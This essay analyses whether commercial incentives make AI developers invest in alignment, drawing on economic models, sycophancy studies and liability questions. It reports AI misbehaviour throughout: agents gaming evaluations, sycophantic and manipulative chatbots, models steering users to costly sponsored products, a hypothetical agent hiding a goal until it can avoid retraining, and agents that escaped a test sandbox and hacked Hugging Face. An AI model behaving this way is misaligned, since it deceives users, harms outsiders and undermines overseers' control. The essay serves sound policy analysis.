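Two forces act on the left side. Pinter calls the first "price discipline". If agents everywhere divert more, the supply of useful AI falls. Staff have less of it to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. With useful AI scarcer and labour cheaper, another unit of useful work adds more to profit, so Π′(*u*) rises. This discourages further diversion.

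The second force is aggregate risk. Diversion can damage systems that many firms share, causing a common loss with probability 1 − e^(−ξ*D*), where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. The loss destroys income but doesn't affect the agent's score. As the risk grows, *h*(*D*) falls and useful work becomes less attractive compared with gaming the evaluation. If the loss reduced scores in the same proportion as income, this force would disappear.

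When the second force is strong enough, the same economy can settle in two very different states. In Pinter's illustration, ξ is 5 and a common loss destroys 99 percent of output. The parameters imply roughly these values:

| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Probability of a common loss | 14% | 99% |
| Share of profit that firms expect to keep | 86% | 2% |
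| Profit from one more unit of useful work, before any loss | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Output before any loss | 0.99 | 0.66 |

Price discipline is working in the second column, since useful work is about five times as profitable at the margin. But firms expect to keep so little of the profit that it hardly matters. Each state sustains itself. If agents expect little diversion, profit is worth pursuing and they divert little, while if they expect a lot, profit looks nearly worthless and they divert a lot. (There is a third solution at 35 percent, but it is unstable, because small errors in what agents expect grow instead of dying out.)

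In the same illustration, making the agents about 18 percent more misaligned, as measured by ψ, eliminates the low-diversion state. A market could therefore keep misaligned agents in check for a long time and then fail after a fairly small change.

### Too much capacity

Pinter then lets owners choose how much AI capacity to install. Each owner foresees how much its own agent will divert, but takes wages as given, as well as the common risk. When all firms expand together, both change, with three effects:

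- Wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more.
- The extra diversion raises the common risk, which weakens the agents' incentive to do useful work even further.
- People are more likely to suffer the loss itself.

In one numerical example, firms install 1 unit of capacity, although 0.86 would be best for people. At 1 unit, the marginal cost of capacity is 0.200, while its marginal benefit to society is only 0.141. More generally, firms install more capacity than is best for people when agents divert some of it and the feedback from risk is weak enough to die out, as it does in the low-diversion state.

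With two sectors the conclusion can reverse. If consumers want software and devices together, and device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, which makes useful work on it more profitable, so agents in that sector divert less of their capacity. In Pinter's example, agents divert 61 percent of their capacity in one sector and 0.25 percent in the other. Adding a unit of capacity to the low-diversion sector lowers total diversion by about 0.02 units, while adding it to the high-diversion sector raises total diversion by 0.63. The market installs too little capacity in the low-diversion sector and too much in the high-diversion one.

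This matters for policy because a tax on AI capacity helps in one sector and hurts in the other. A uniform tax still does some good overall in the example. The reversal disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other. Pinter warns that setting a different rate for each sector would require precise estimates that nobody has yet.

### Does the market buy enough checking?

In an extension of the model, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for the agent to get credit for code that doesn't work. Pinter finds that owners don't necessarily buy too little verification, even though part of the benefit goes to other firms. When all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, so each firm gains less than it expected. Owners would buy slightly too much verification if there were no common risk, and could buy too much or too little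 if there were.

The clear gain comes when firms move a little money from computing capacity to verification. Agents then have less capacity but waste less of it, so diversion falls without reducing useful output, and people face a smaller risk of the common loss. A company could therefore spend a reasonable amount on alignment in absolute terms and still spend too little relative to capacity. Of the results in the two 2026 models, this one probably bears most directly on how AI companies divide their money, although the firms in that model use AI rather than develop it.

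### Where the numbers come from

None of these examples is an estimate of real conditions. To gauge the magnitudes, Pinter asked four AI models (versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok) about a hypothetical economy of 10,000 software firms over one year. Each gave three sets of answers on how much agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10 percent, and how much income would remain afterward.

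The AI models' central answers imply that agents divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity, that the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 percent, and that there is only one equilibrium. Feedback from the common risk adds at most about 0.13 percentage points of diversion. But the low diversion is largely an assumption that the AI models supplied. Under their more pessimistic answers, the probability of a common loss is 68 percent in one of 36 scenarios and 83 percent in another. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory, and it is weak evidence because AI models have no obvious way of knowing how often agents like themselves will misbehave, and a misaligned one might not answer honestly.

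### Small harm and shared harm

Tsoy's more encouraging results depend on the harm being small. The formula for *k*ₘ is an approximation that holds when accident costs are small compared with a firm's profit margin and AI doesn't give any firm enough of an advantage to drive out its rivals. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk and considers only errors that become steadily rarer as firms add training data. The model wouldn't work for a catastrophe, for at least two reasons. A firm can't lose more than it is worth, so beyond some point *b* would stop rising with the damage. Firms also learn to prevent common accidents partly by seeing them happen, and they can't learn that way from a disaster that happens only once.

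Pinter's finding of excessive investment depends mainly on the harm being shared. Of the three effects that owners ignore, two exist only because all firms share the loss. The third, the rise in wages, disappears if owners commit to hiring staff before their agents divide up the capacity. If the common risk also stays fixed, the owner's choice matches society's at the margin, even though agents still divert capacity. Even a small common loss creates a gap between private and social interests if diversion makes the loss more likely, though the gap is then small.

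Concentration might not close this gap, even though a large enough company would bear more of the risk it creates. Pinter examines a related case in which a single AI controller directs the agents of many firms. The controller considers the risk to all its clients, which discourages diversion, but it also considers the money they save when diversion lowers wages, which encourages it. Either effect can be larger.

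Both models also leave out many of the decisions a frontier developer makes. In Pinter's model, firms can check an agent but nobody trains one, so there is no alignment research to fund. Tsoy's provider trains its model but has no competitors. Tsoy sketches an extension with several competing providers, in which fees fall but safety investment stays the same. The extension still assumes that accidents are small, so it doesn't show what competing developers would do about a risk that is both large and shared.

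## Which kinds of misalignment do customers miss, or even reward?

Unlike the firms in Tsoy's and Pinter's models, real customers often don't know how their AI misbehaves or what the misbehavior costs them. They may enjoy a fault, such as a chatbot's flattery, or have no way of seeing it, as when a model has a goal that it never acts on in ordinary use. Fixing such faults brings in little revenue, even when they could hurt the customers themselves.

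### How approval turns into flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. It can come from the same kind of training that made InstructGPT useful. If the people judging answers slightly prefer ones that agree with them, the reward model scores agreement higher, and the main model learns to agree more.

Training on a slight preference for flattery can make a model flatter almost all the time. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 60 percent of the time. By the formula used for InstructGPT, the flattering answer's reward score is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. In theory, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.4/*w*), where *w* is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the original model. If *w* is 0.1, a model that used to flatter half the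 time ends up flattering about 98 percent of the time.

Customers are most likely to miss or reward misalignment when nobody can check the answer. An accounting firm eventually finds out whether its accounts balance, but someone asking whether to leave a job or a partner has no similar way to test the advice. People increasingly ask chatbots such questions. According to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026), work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 percent of consumer requests to ChatGPT, and advice overtook writing.

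### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, including to how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

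Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it. OpenAI put its users' approval ahead of its testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

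The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and published a harsher account. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled it when the A/B test showed that users kept coming back, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success, according to The Decoder's summary of the investigation. OpenAI says that its testers worried more about tone and style and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, the company gave more weight to users' approval.

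OpenAI started withdrawing the update on April 28, four days after the release began. That is fast for a product with 500 million weekly users (the figure in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), and it counts in favour of market discipline. But the flattery was so extreme that it became a news story. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the programmer Simon Willison mentioned hearing from several journalists who wanted to write about it. Milder flattery might have pleased users in the A/B test without embarrassing anyone. The problem also seems to have started before the update, so restoring the previous version is unlikely to have fixed it. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already getting puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

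Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o. Fortune reported protests from users who found the newer model cold. Users had already saved GPT-4o from retirement once. This time OpenAI was willing to disappoint them, but it risked little by doing so, because only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day.

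### Do people prefer a model that harms their judgement?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how sycophantic models are and how their sycophancy affects people. The researchers gave 11 leading models 11,587 prompts in which people asked for advice or described something they had done. The models endorsed people's actions 49 percent more often than human respondents did. 2,000 of the prompts came from a Reddit forum whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, yet the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of these cases. The Decoder recounted one example, in which a person had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-rated human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

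Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or disagreed with them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of chat with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The table compares the people who got sycophantic replies with those who didn't.

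| | Imagined dispute, varying the reply's warmth (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply seemed human (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The live chat was the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects, but one conversation still moved people's view of their own conduct by about a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75 percent of those who had received an AI reply that disagreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received a sycophantic one.

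Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic model more and, in the live chat, were 13 percent more inclined to return to it with similar questions. They often described it as "objective" or "fair". People who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than people who believed a human had, but it swayed their judgement just as much, so labelling replies as AI-written is unlikely to solve the problem.

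Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone probably won't reduce sycophancy. Their results support this in the short run but are weaker evidence about the long run, because participants reported their intentions right after a single exchange, before they could experience the effects of leaving a quarrel unresolved. Someone who later loses a friend might trust the chatbot less, if they connect the loss to its replies. The experiments also lacked a neutral reply, so the preference for sycophantic replies may come partly from disliking criticism rather than enjoying flattery. In both cases, a developer has the same reason to make its model agreeable.

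*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found similar evidence in real conversations with Claude. A small share of them could leave users with less control over their own beliefs or decisions, in ways they would regret. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than ordinary ones. Even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored disempowering answers higher.

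In an MIT simulation, a chatbot that always agreed led half of the simulated users into delusion (Rijo, 2026, *Always-sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*). Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't end it, presumably because it could still pick the truths that suited the user. Even simulated users who had been told about sycophancy remained vulnerable when the chatbot was sycophantic 10 to 50 percent of the time. Simulated people behave only as their designers assume, so these figures don't measure how often this happens to real users.

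### Products that sell company

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o pose as a user of popular companion apps, chat for four rounds and say goodbye. The apps replied to 37 percent of 1,200 farewells with a manipulative tactic. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), while others hinted at something the user would miss.

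The researchers then tried these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. But the tactics also made people more likely to say that they would quit the app and criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A company that looked only at time spent would miss this commercial harm. The harm also gives companies a reason to prefer subtler tactics that users don't resent.

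More engagement isn't always bad for users. A study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to fare worse, but that may be because unhappy people use it more.

A business can also buy a model to persuade other people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for simulated audiences. A 6.3 percent rise in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 percent rise in social media engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation, despite instructions to the models to stay truthful. A seller who pays for such a model benefits from the extra sales and may never check how the model made them.

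### Advertising

Advertising gives the developer a second group of customers, who want the chatbot to influence its users. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that advertisements would not affect ChatGPT's answers and that it would not optimise for time spent. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that advertisements were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, and mentioned plans for "more native" ways for businesses to reach users. OpenAI has told investors to expect $100 billion from advertising in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That is about two and a half times what the whole company earned, at an annual rate, in the third quarter of 2026.

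Users can't verify OpenAI's promise about answers, because they would need access to its training data and methods to tell whether it had tilted a recommendation towards an advertiser. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes this criticism, which doesn't show that OpenAI has done this.

Many current models would readily steer customers towards a sponsor's product, though. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The company's instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour those airlines. When the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, 18 of the 23 models still recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent and Claude 4.5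 Opus in 28 percent. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsor's predatory loans 71 percent of the time. The study did not test ChatGPT's actual advertisements, which appear separately from the answers. A model that pushes the expensive flight has operator alignment, since the booking company gets what it wanted, and the traveller who overpays may never learn that a cheaper seat existed.

The fear of driving users away does restrain advertising to some extent. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a monopoly chatbot company that offers several plans. Each plan has a level of quality *q*, an amount of advertising α and a price *T*. A user who values quality at θ gets a benefit of

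θ*g*(*q*, α) − *T*,

where *g* is the quality that remains after advertising has made the answers less useful or less credible. More advertising lowers *g*, so users will pay less for the plan. In the model, advertising can fund a useful service for people who would otherwise get none. But plans with a moderate amount of advertising get worse, which leaves subscribers with poorer alternatives, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service. A moderate cap on advertising can be better for users overall than either a ban or no limit.

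The restraint works only if users notice that *g* has fallen. If an answer quietly steers them towards a sponsor, the company gains advertising revenue and loses no subscriptions. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which disclosing an advertisement for a product that users had asked about lowered their trust in the AI. A company that hid its advertising would risk a scandal, but until one broke, it might look more trustworthy than an honest competitor.

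### Faults that never show in ordinary use

Suppose two agents reconcile accounts equally well, but only the first is aligned. The second has a goal of its own, but it can work out that its developer would retrain it if it misbehaved, so it cooperates until it can act without being stopped. Both complete 10,000 jobs without a lapse. A customer who can judge them only by their work will buy the cheaper one. If the first agent's developer spent $10 million making sure that the agent had no hidden goal, the spending earns it nothing. In the notation used earlier, *R*′(*s*) is zero for this kind of spending.

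Selling to huge numbers of people exposes some faults that tests miss. If a model does something harmful at random in one conversation out of a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1 percent chance of catching it, whereas 100 million conversations will contain about 100 cases. But hidden misalignment needn't be random, and the second agent could behave well in all 100 million conversations because none of them gives it the opportunity it is waiting for.

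Testing has a similar weakness. The International AI Safety Report 2026 noted that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, and in some experiments they behaved worse when researchers suppressed the internal signs that they had noticed. A model may simply have learned that certain situations call for its best behaviour, much as drivers slow down when they see a police car, so this doesn't prove that it has hidden goals. But it makes good scores, which developers now use in their advertising, less reassuring. A developer that trains its model until the bad results disappear may have removed the fault or may have taught the model to spot the test, and its customers would be equally pleased either way.

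Economists call a product a credence good when buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are an example, since most drivers can't tell whether they needed the new part. Buyers of credence goods rely on experts and inspectors, and a developer that could prove its model was aligned might be able to charge more for it. Some people who work on AI safety expect this effect to be small, because social and environmental labels change customers' behaviour only slightly and because they suspect that fewer than 500 people could check the proof. The comparison with labels is imperfect, since customers would benefit personally from an AI that doesn't betray them. They could also defer to a government institute that had checked the proof, as patients defer to drug regulators. The bigger obstacle is that nobody can yet reliably show that a model has no hidden goals, so an inspector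 would have little to certify.

Customers have also put up with faults they could see. When OpenAI's o3 and other models of 2025 lied blatantly about their work, many people complained but kept using them because they were capable. At least one sceptic of customer pressure said they had switched to them too. The GPT-6 Astra tests suggest that developers have since reduced this kind of lying, so complaints may have worked slowly. But customers can't complain about a fault that hasn't appeared yet. Frightening experimental results could partly make up for this, since customers might demand safer models after seeing researchers catch one carrying out a plan against its developer.

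### Which safety research has a buyer?

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who has worked for the AI policy group Encode, asked in August 2026 whether ordinary business pressure will solve the hard alignment problems. The answer depends partly on which kinds of research are profitable enough for companies to fund. Customers will clearly pay for models that follow instructions better. Interpretability is more disputed as an investment. It might help engineers choose better training data, for example, but reliable methods are expensive to develop and to run on large models, and engineers can often guess without them which data will help.

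Companies have reasons besides direct commercial value to fund safety research. A safety team helps a company recruit and keep employees who worry about AI, improves its image and may make regulation less burdensome. Some people think companies also see interpretability as a way to train engineers who can later work on products, though others doubt this motivates them much. One person familiar with the field guesses that direct commercial value accounts for less than half the funding of company teams that focus on catastrophic risk. If that's roughly right, much of this research depends on a company's convictions or its concern for its image. The research would then be easy to cut if money ran short, and a company could get much of the benefit to its image just by having a team, whether or not the team's methods worked.

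Research on supervising systems more capable than people has no customers today. A developer that expects to build such systems soon has some reason to start early, and a reason to look for hidden goals in the models it already uses to work on its own code. But if it publishes what it learns, its competitors benefit too, so each developer may be tempted to wait for someone else to fund the research.

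Optimists reply that the faults customers complain about share causes with the dangerous ones. Sycophancy, reward hacking and false reports of success can all arise when training rewards whatever looks good to the judge. Scheming might arise in the same way. If so, a company that fixed the cause to sell more agents would also reduce the danger. Anthropic reported some evidence for this in November 2025. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also became more willing to deceive people and sabotage safety research, and preventing the cheating prevented much of this other behavior.

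Pessimists can also cite the same experiments. After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. A company that tested only the chats would have thought the problem was solved. GPT-6 Astra is a more recent cause for concern because its test scores improved while its reasoning became harder to monitor.

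An experiment could help settle this. One team would train hidden goals into several models that also had ordinary faults. A second team, unaware of the goals, would fix only what customers complained about. If the hidden goals usually disappeared too, Calvin's question would have a much more hopeful answer. If the complaints stopped but the goals remained, commercial pressure would be producing models that only look aligned. Planted goals may be easier or harder to remove than goals that arise by accident, so it would also be worth checking whether models with fewer visible faults behave better in situations they can't recognise as tests.

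## Who pays when a model harms outsiders?

People harmed by a model they never bought have to rely on the law or on the developer's goodwill. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' computers during an internal test. The aftermath shows how much of the cost of such harm the developer bears.

### The attack on Hugging Face

While OpenAI was measuring how good several of its models were at hacking, some agents got stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. They left the test environment to look for answers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell, though some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The attack was reward hacking, but most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's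 grading would have accepted, so it didn't improve their scores.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and copied private test material into a public dataset. Nolan (2026) reported in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* that they also got into an account belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Modal's technology chief said the company's own platform "wasn't compromised", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In its first disclosure, which it later updated, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services that the agents had entered during the attack. The attack didn't touch the data of OpenAI's customers or interrupt the products they used.

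Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and for the agents' records, so that researchers could study them. OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, though it helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defence. Delangue's demand may be for far more than the attack cost. Hugging Face survived the attack, and by September the chipmaker Nvidia was buying it for $13 billion, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia to spend billions on Hugging Face* (2026).

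OpenAI spent 3 million hours of processor time on its own investigation. Experts interviewed for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued this time at $4 million to $15 million, and Forlini considered $7 million a safe guess. In the third quarter, OpenAI took in about $7 million in revenue every hour and a half. Some of the investigation's cost may not have been extra spending, because OpenAI could have taken the processors from its research budget.

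The delay to its research probably cost OpenAI much more. The company paused some training of the models it was preparing for release, moved staff to security and alignment, and still had its largest planned training run on hold in late August. It described the cost as significant but gave no figure. OpenAI also had a share listing to protect, and Forlini expected its handling of the attack to affect the share price.

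OpenAI then tightened the isolation of its test environments. It also began requiring automatic monitoring of reasoning whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a severe alert, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

Some of these protections existed before the attack. OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents, and it found afterwards that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding the model in ChatGPT can make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer. Customers were getting protections that outsiders weren't, as one would expect if safety spending follows revenue.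 But there are more innocent explanations. OpenAI had removed some safeguards on purpose to learn the most its models could do. That doesn't explain the missing monitoring, which may have been a mistake. One internal team had seen warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand what those signs meant.

### Harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace

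Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who called the costs that a developer's test imposes on third parties "a classic externality". Courts can correct an externality by making the developer compensate its victims, but they often can't when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes this market failure.

These problems multiply. Suppose a flaw in a model leads banks to turn down a million people for loans they should have got, at a cost of $100 each. Hardly anyone sues over $100, so perhaps one in ten joins a claim. Only one in five of those can prove that the model was at fault. The developer pays ten years later, and if it can earn 15 percent a year on its money, it needs to set aside only about 25 cents today for each dollar it will owe. The expected cost to the developer is then

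$100 million × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = $500,000.

A developer that cares only about profit wouldn't spend $1 million to prevent this $100 million harm.

The attack on Hugging Face was an easy case by comparison. It had one main victim, the damage happened over days, and OpenAI admitted responsibility. Even so, OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to its own agents until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Much of the evidence was in OpenAI's records, and the company had searched more than 7 billion of them by early August. An outsider who suspects that a company's agent caused a loss can't search that company's records.

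It is also unclear which law such a victim would use. The main US law against hacking requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, so Mondaq's commentary suggests that a negligence claim may fit better. The agents' autonomy probably wouldn't excuse the company. The law firm Clyde & Co expects responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control the models (*When AI Becomes the Threat Actor*, 2026).

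### When the harm is larger than the company

Even a perfect court can't collect more money than a company has. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a model with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, and a $3 billion safeguard would eliminate that risk.

| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $5 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Expected loss | $5 billion | $1 billion |
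| Cost of the safeguard | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Net result of buying it | $2 billion gain | $2 billion loss |

Society would want the safeguard, but the developer would reject it, because the safeguard would pay for itself only if the company were worth more than $3 trillion. More generally, if the chance of a disaster is *p*, the harm is *H* and the company is worth *V*, the company's expected loss is *p* times the smaller of *H* and *V*. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when the harm exceeds what it is worth, since a court can't make it pay in full. A startup worth $5 billion would spend at most $5 million on the same danger.

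A measure that cut the harm from $5 trillion to $2 trillion would save society $3 billion in expectation but save the developer nothing, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

One reply is that many shareholders also own shares across the rest of the stock market. A $5 trillion disaster would hurt their other investments, so they should want the safeguard even if the developer alone wouldn't. That is a fair point about pension funds, but it matters less if the decision is made by a founder whose wealth is mostly in one company. The example also assumes that everybody knows the 0.1 percent figure. Nobody does in practice, and a company that would have to pay for the safeguard has a motive to believe the lower estimates.

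Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making developers pay for near misses while they still have the money. In the example, the developer avoids paying for $4 trillion of the harm, or $4 billion in expectation. If there is also a 10 percent chance of a smaller accident that reveals the same danger, a court could make up the difference by adding $40 billion in punitive damages when that accident happens. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could be such an accident. The U.S. Supreme Court, however, has generally disapproved of punitive damages of ten or more times the actual loss. Under that limit, an accident that did $10 million of damage would bring less than $100 million in punitive damages, far short of the $40 billion needed.

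### Would compulsory insurance close the gap?

Governments could instead require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. If the developer in the example had to buy $5 trillion of cover, a fair premium would be $5 billion without the safeguard and close to nothing with it. The developer would therefore install the safeguard, spending $3 billion to save nearly $5 billion in premiums. Because the insurer would pay for any disaster, it would also have a reason to inspect the developer's work.

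However, nobody can sell that much cover. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had less than $1 trillion of combined capital in 2025. A more realistic requirement might be $50 billion. That would make a large difference to the $5 billion startup, whose premium would reflect ten times as much harm as it could pay for on its own. It would hardly change the total at stake for a company worth $1 trillion, so most of the benefit there would have to come from the insurer's inspections and from paying premiums every year instead of a bill after a disaster.

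Insurance can also make things worse, because a company that pays the same premium whatever it does has less to lose from an accident than it would without insurance. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares cases in which insurers reduced harm with cases in which they didn't. Trout finds that insurance has the most potential to help where something already distorts a company's choices, such as its inability to pay for a disaster, pressure from competitors, or a tendency to ignore rare events. How much of that potential insurers achieve depends on the kind of risk, the company they insure, the kind of insurer and the structure of the insurance market.

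By these criteria, frontier AI is promising, especially for catastrophic accidents that don't involve the product's customers, because the market does least to prevent those. But Trout doesn't expect the benefits to appear without government help. Trout suggests requiring developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine accidents, and encouraging a specialised or jointly owned insurer. Under this proposal, a developer couldn't meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because it would still bear the losses itself.

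The insurance scheme could fail for a few reasons. Insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes. If they can't tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, they will charge both about the same, and developers won't get lower premiums for being safer. Insurers competing for a handful of very large clients may also inspect them less strictly. And one widely used model could cause losses in thousands of places at once, which is the kind of risk insurers find hardest to spread.

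Nuclear power is a partial precedent. The operator of a large American reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a pool that brings the total to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. AI developers might similarly watch one another if they shared an insurer. But the law caps the operators' liability at roughly the size of the pool, so the public would still bear most of the cost of a much larger disaster.

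### Could AI work like medicine?

Drug companies also sell products that could kill people, and they spend heavily on safety testing largely because the law makes it profitable. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration accepts the evidence that it is safe and effective. The company can also be held liable if a danger emerges later. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims. Under similar rules, AI developers would have to do safety research before earning any revenue, including research that customers would never pay for.

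The comparison with drugs is useful but limited in several ways. A drug mostly harms the customer who takes it. Approval and liability work much less well when a drug harms other people. For example, overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that can kill people who never took the pills, and neither approval nor liability makes the manufacturer pay for those deaths.

Drugs and AI models also differ in when they can do harm. A drug does little harm before anyone takes it, and early trials expose only a small number of volunteers. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never going to be sold, and the harm came from the test. A regulator that examined only finished products would have had no say over it. Rules for AI would therefore have to cover training and testing inside the company, more like the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

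Drug trials also work because drugs, unlike some AI models, can't detect that they are being tested. And an approved drug stays the same for decades, whereas OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra within about two months. An approval process that took years, as drug trials do, would severely limit the pace of AI development. Some people would welcome that, but it would also delay any good the models could do.

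### What developers have paid so far

The largest known bill is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors and publishers for downloading copies of their books from pirate websites. That was about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, and less than 1 percent of the company's value at the time. People at the company chose to download the books, so this wasn't a case of misalignment, but it shows that the law can make a harm expensive even when it is spread across many people. US copyright law sets a minimum payment for each work even if the owner can't prove a loss, the authors could sue as a group, and the downloaded files showed whose books Anthropic had taken.

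Payments to settle claims over what chatbots tell people have been less visible. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits by families who blamed the chatbots for harming their children, some of whom had died by suicide. They didn't disclose the terms, so other developers can't easily tell what a similar failure would cost them.

Most of the lawsuits against OpenAI are unresolved. In June 2026, Florida sued the company, accusing it of hiding ChatGPT's risks and ignoring safety warnings. The Florida Attorney General's Office called this the first such suit by a state (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By November, at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). They allege that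 it harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Most of the alleged victims are users, but anyone a user attacks is an outsider, just as Hugging Face was.

The attack led to investigations within weeks. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI on August 3, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). They also told it to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack. Alabama later opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported.

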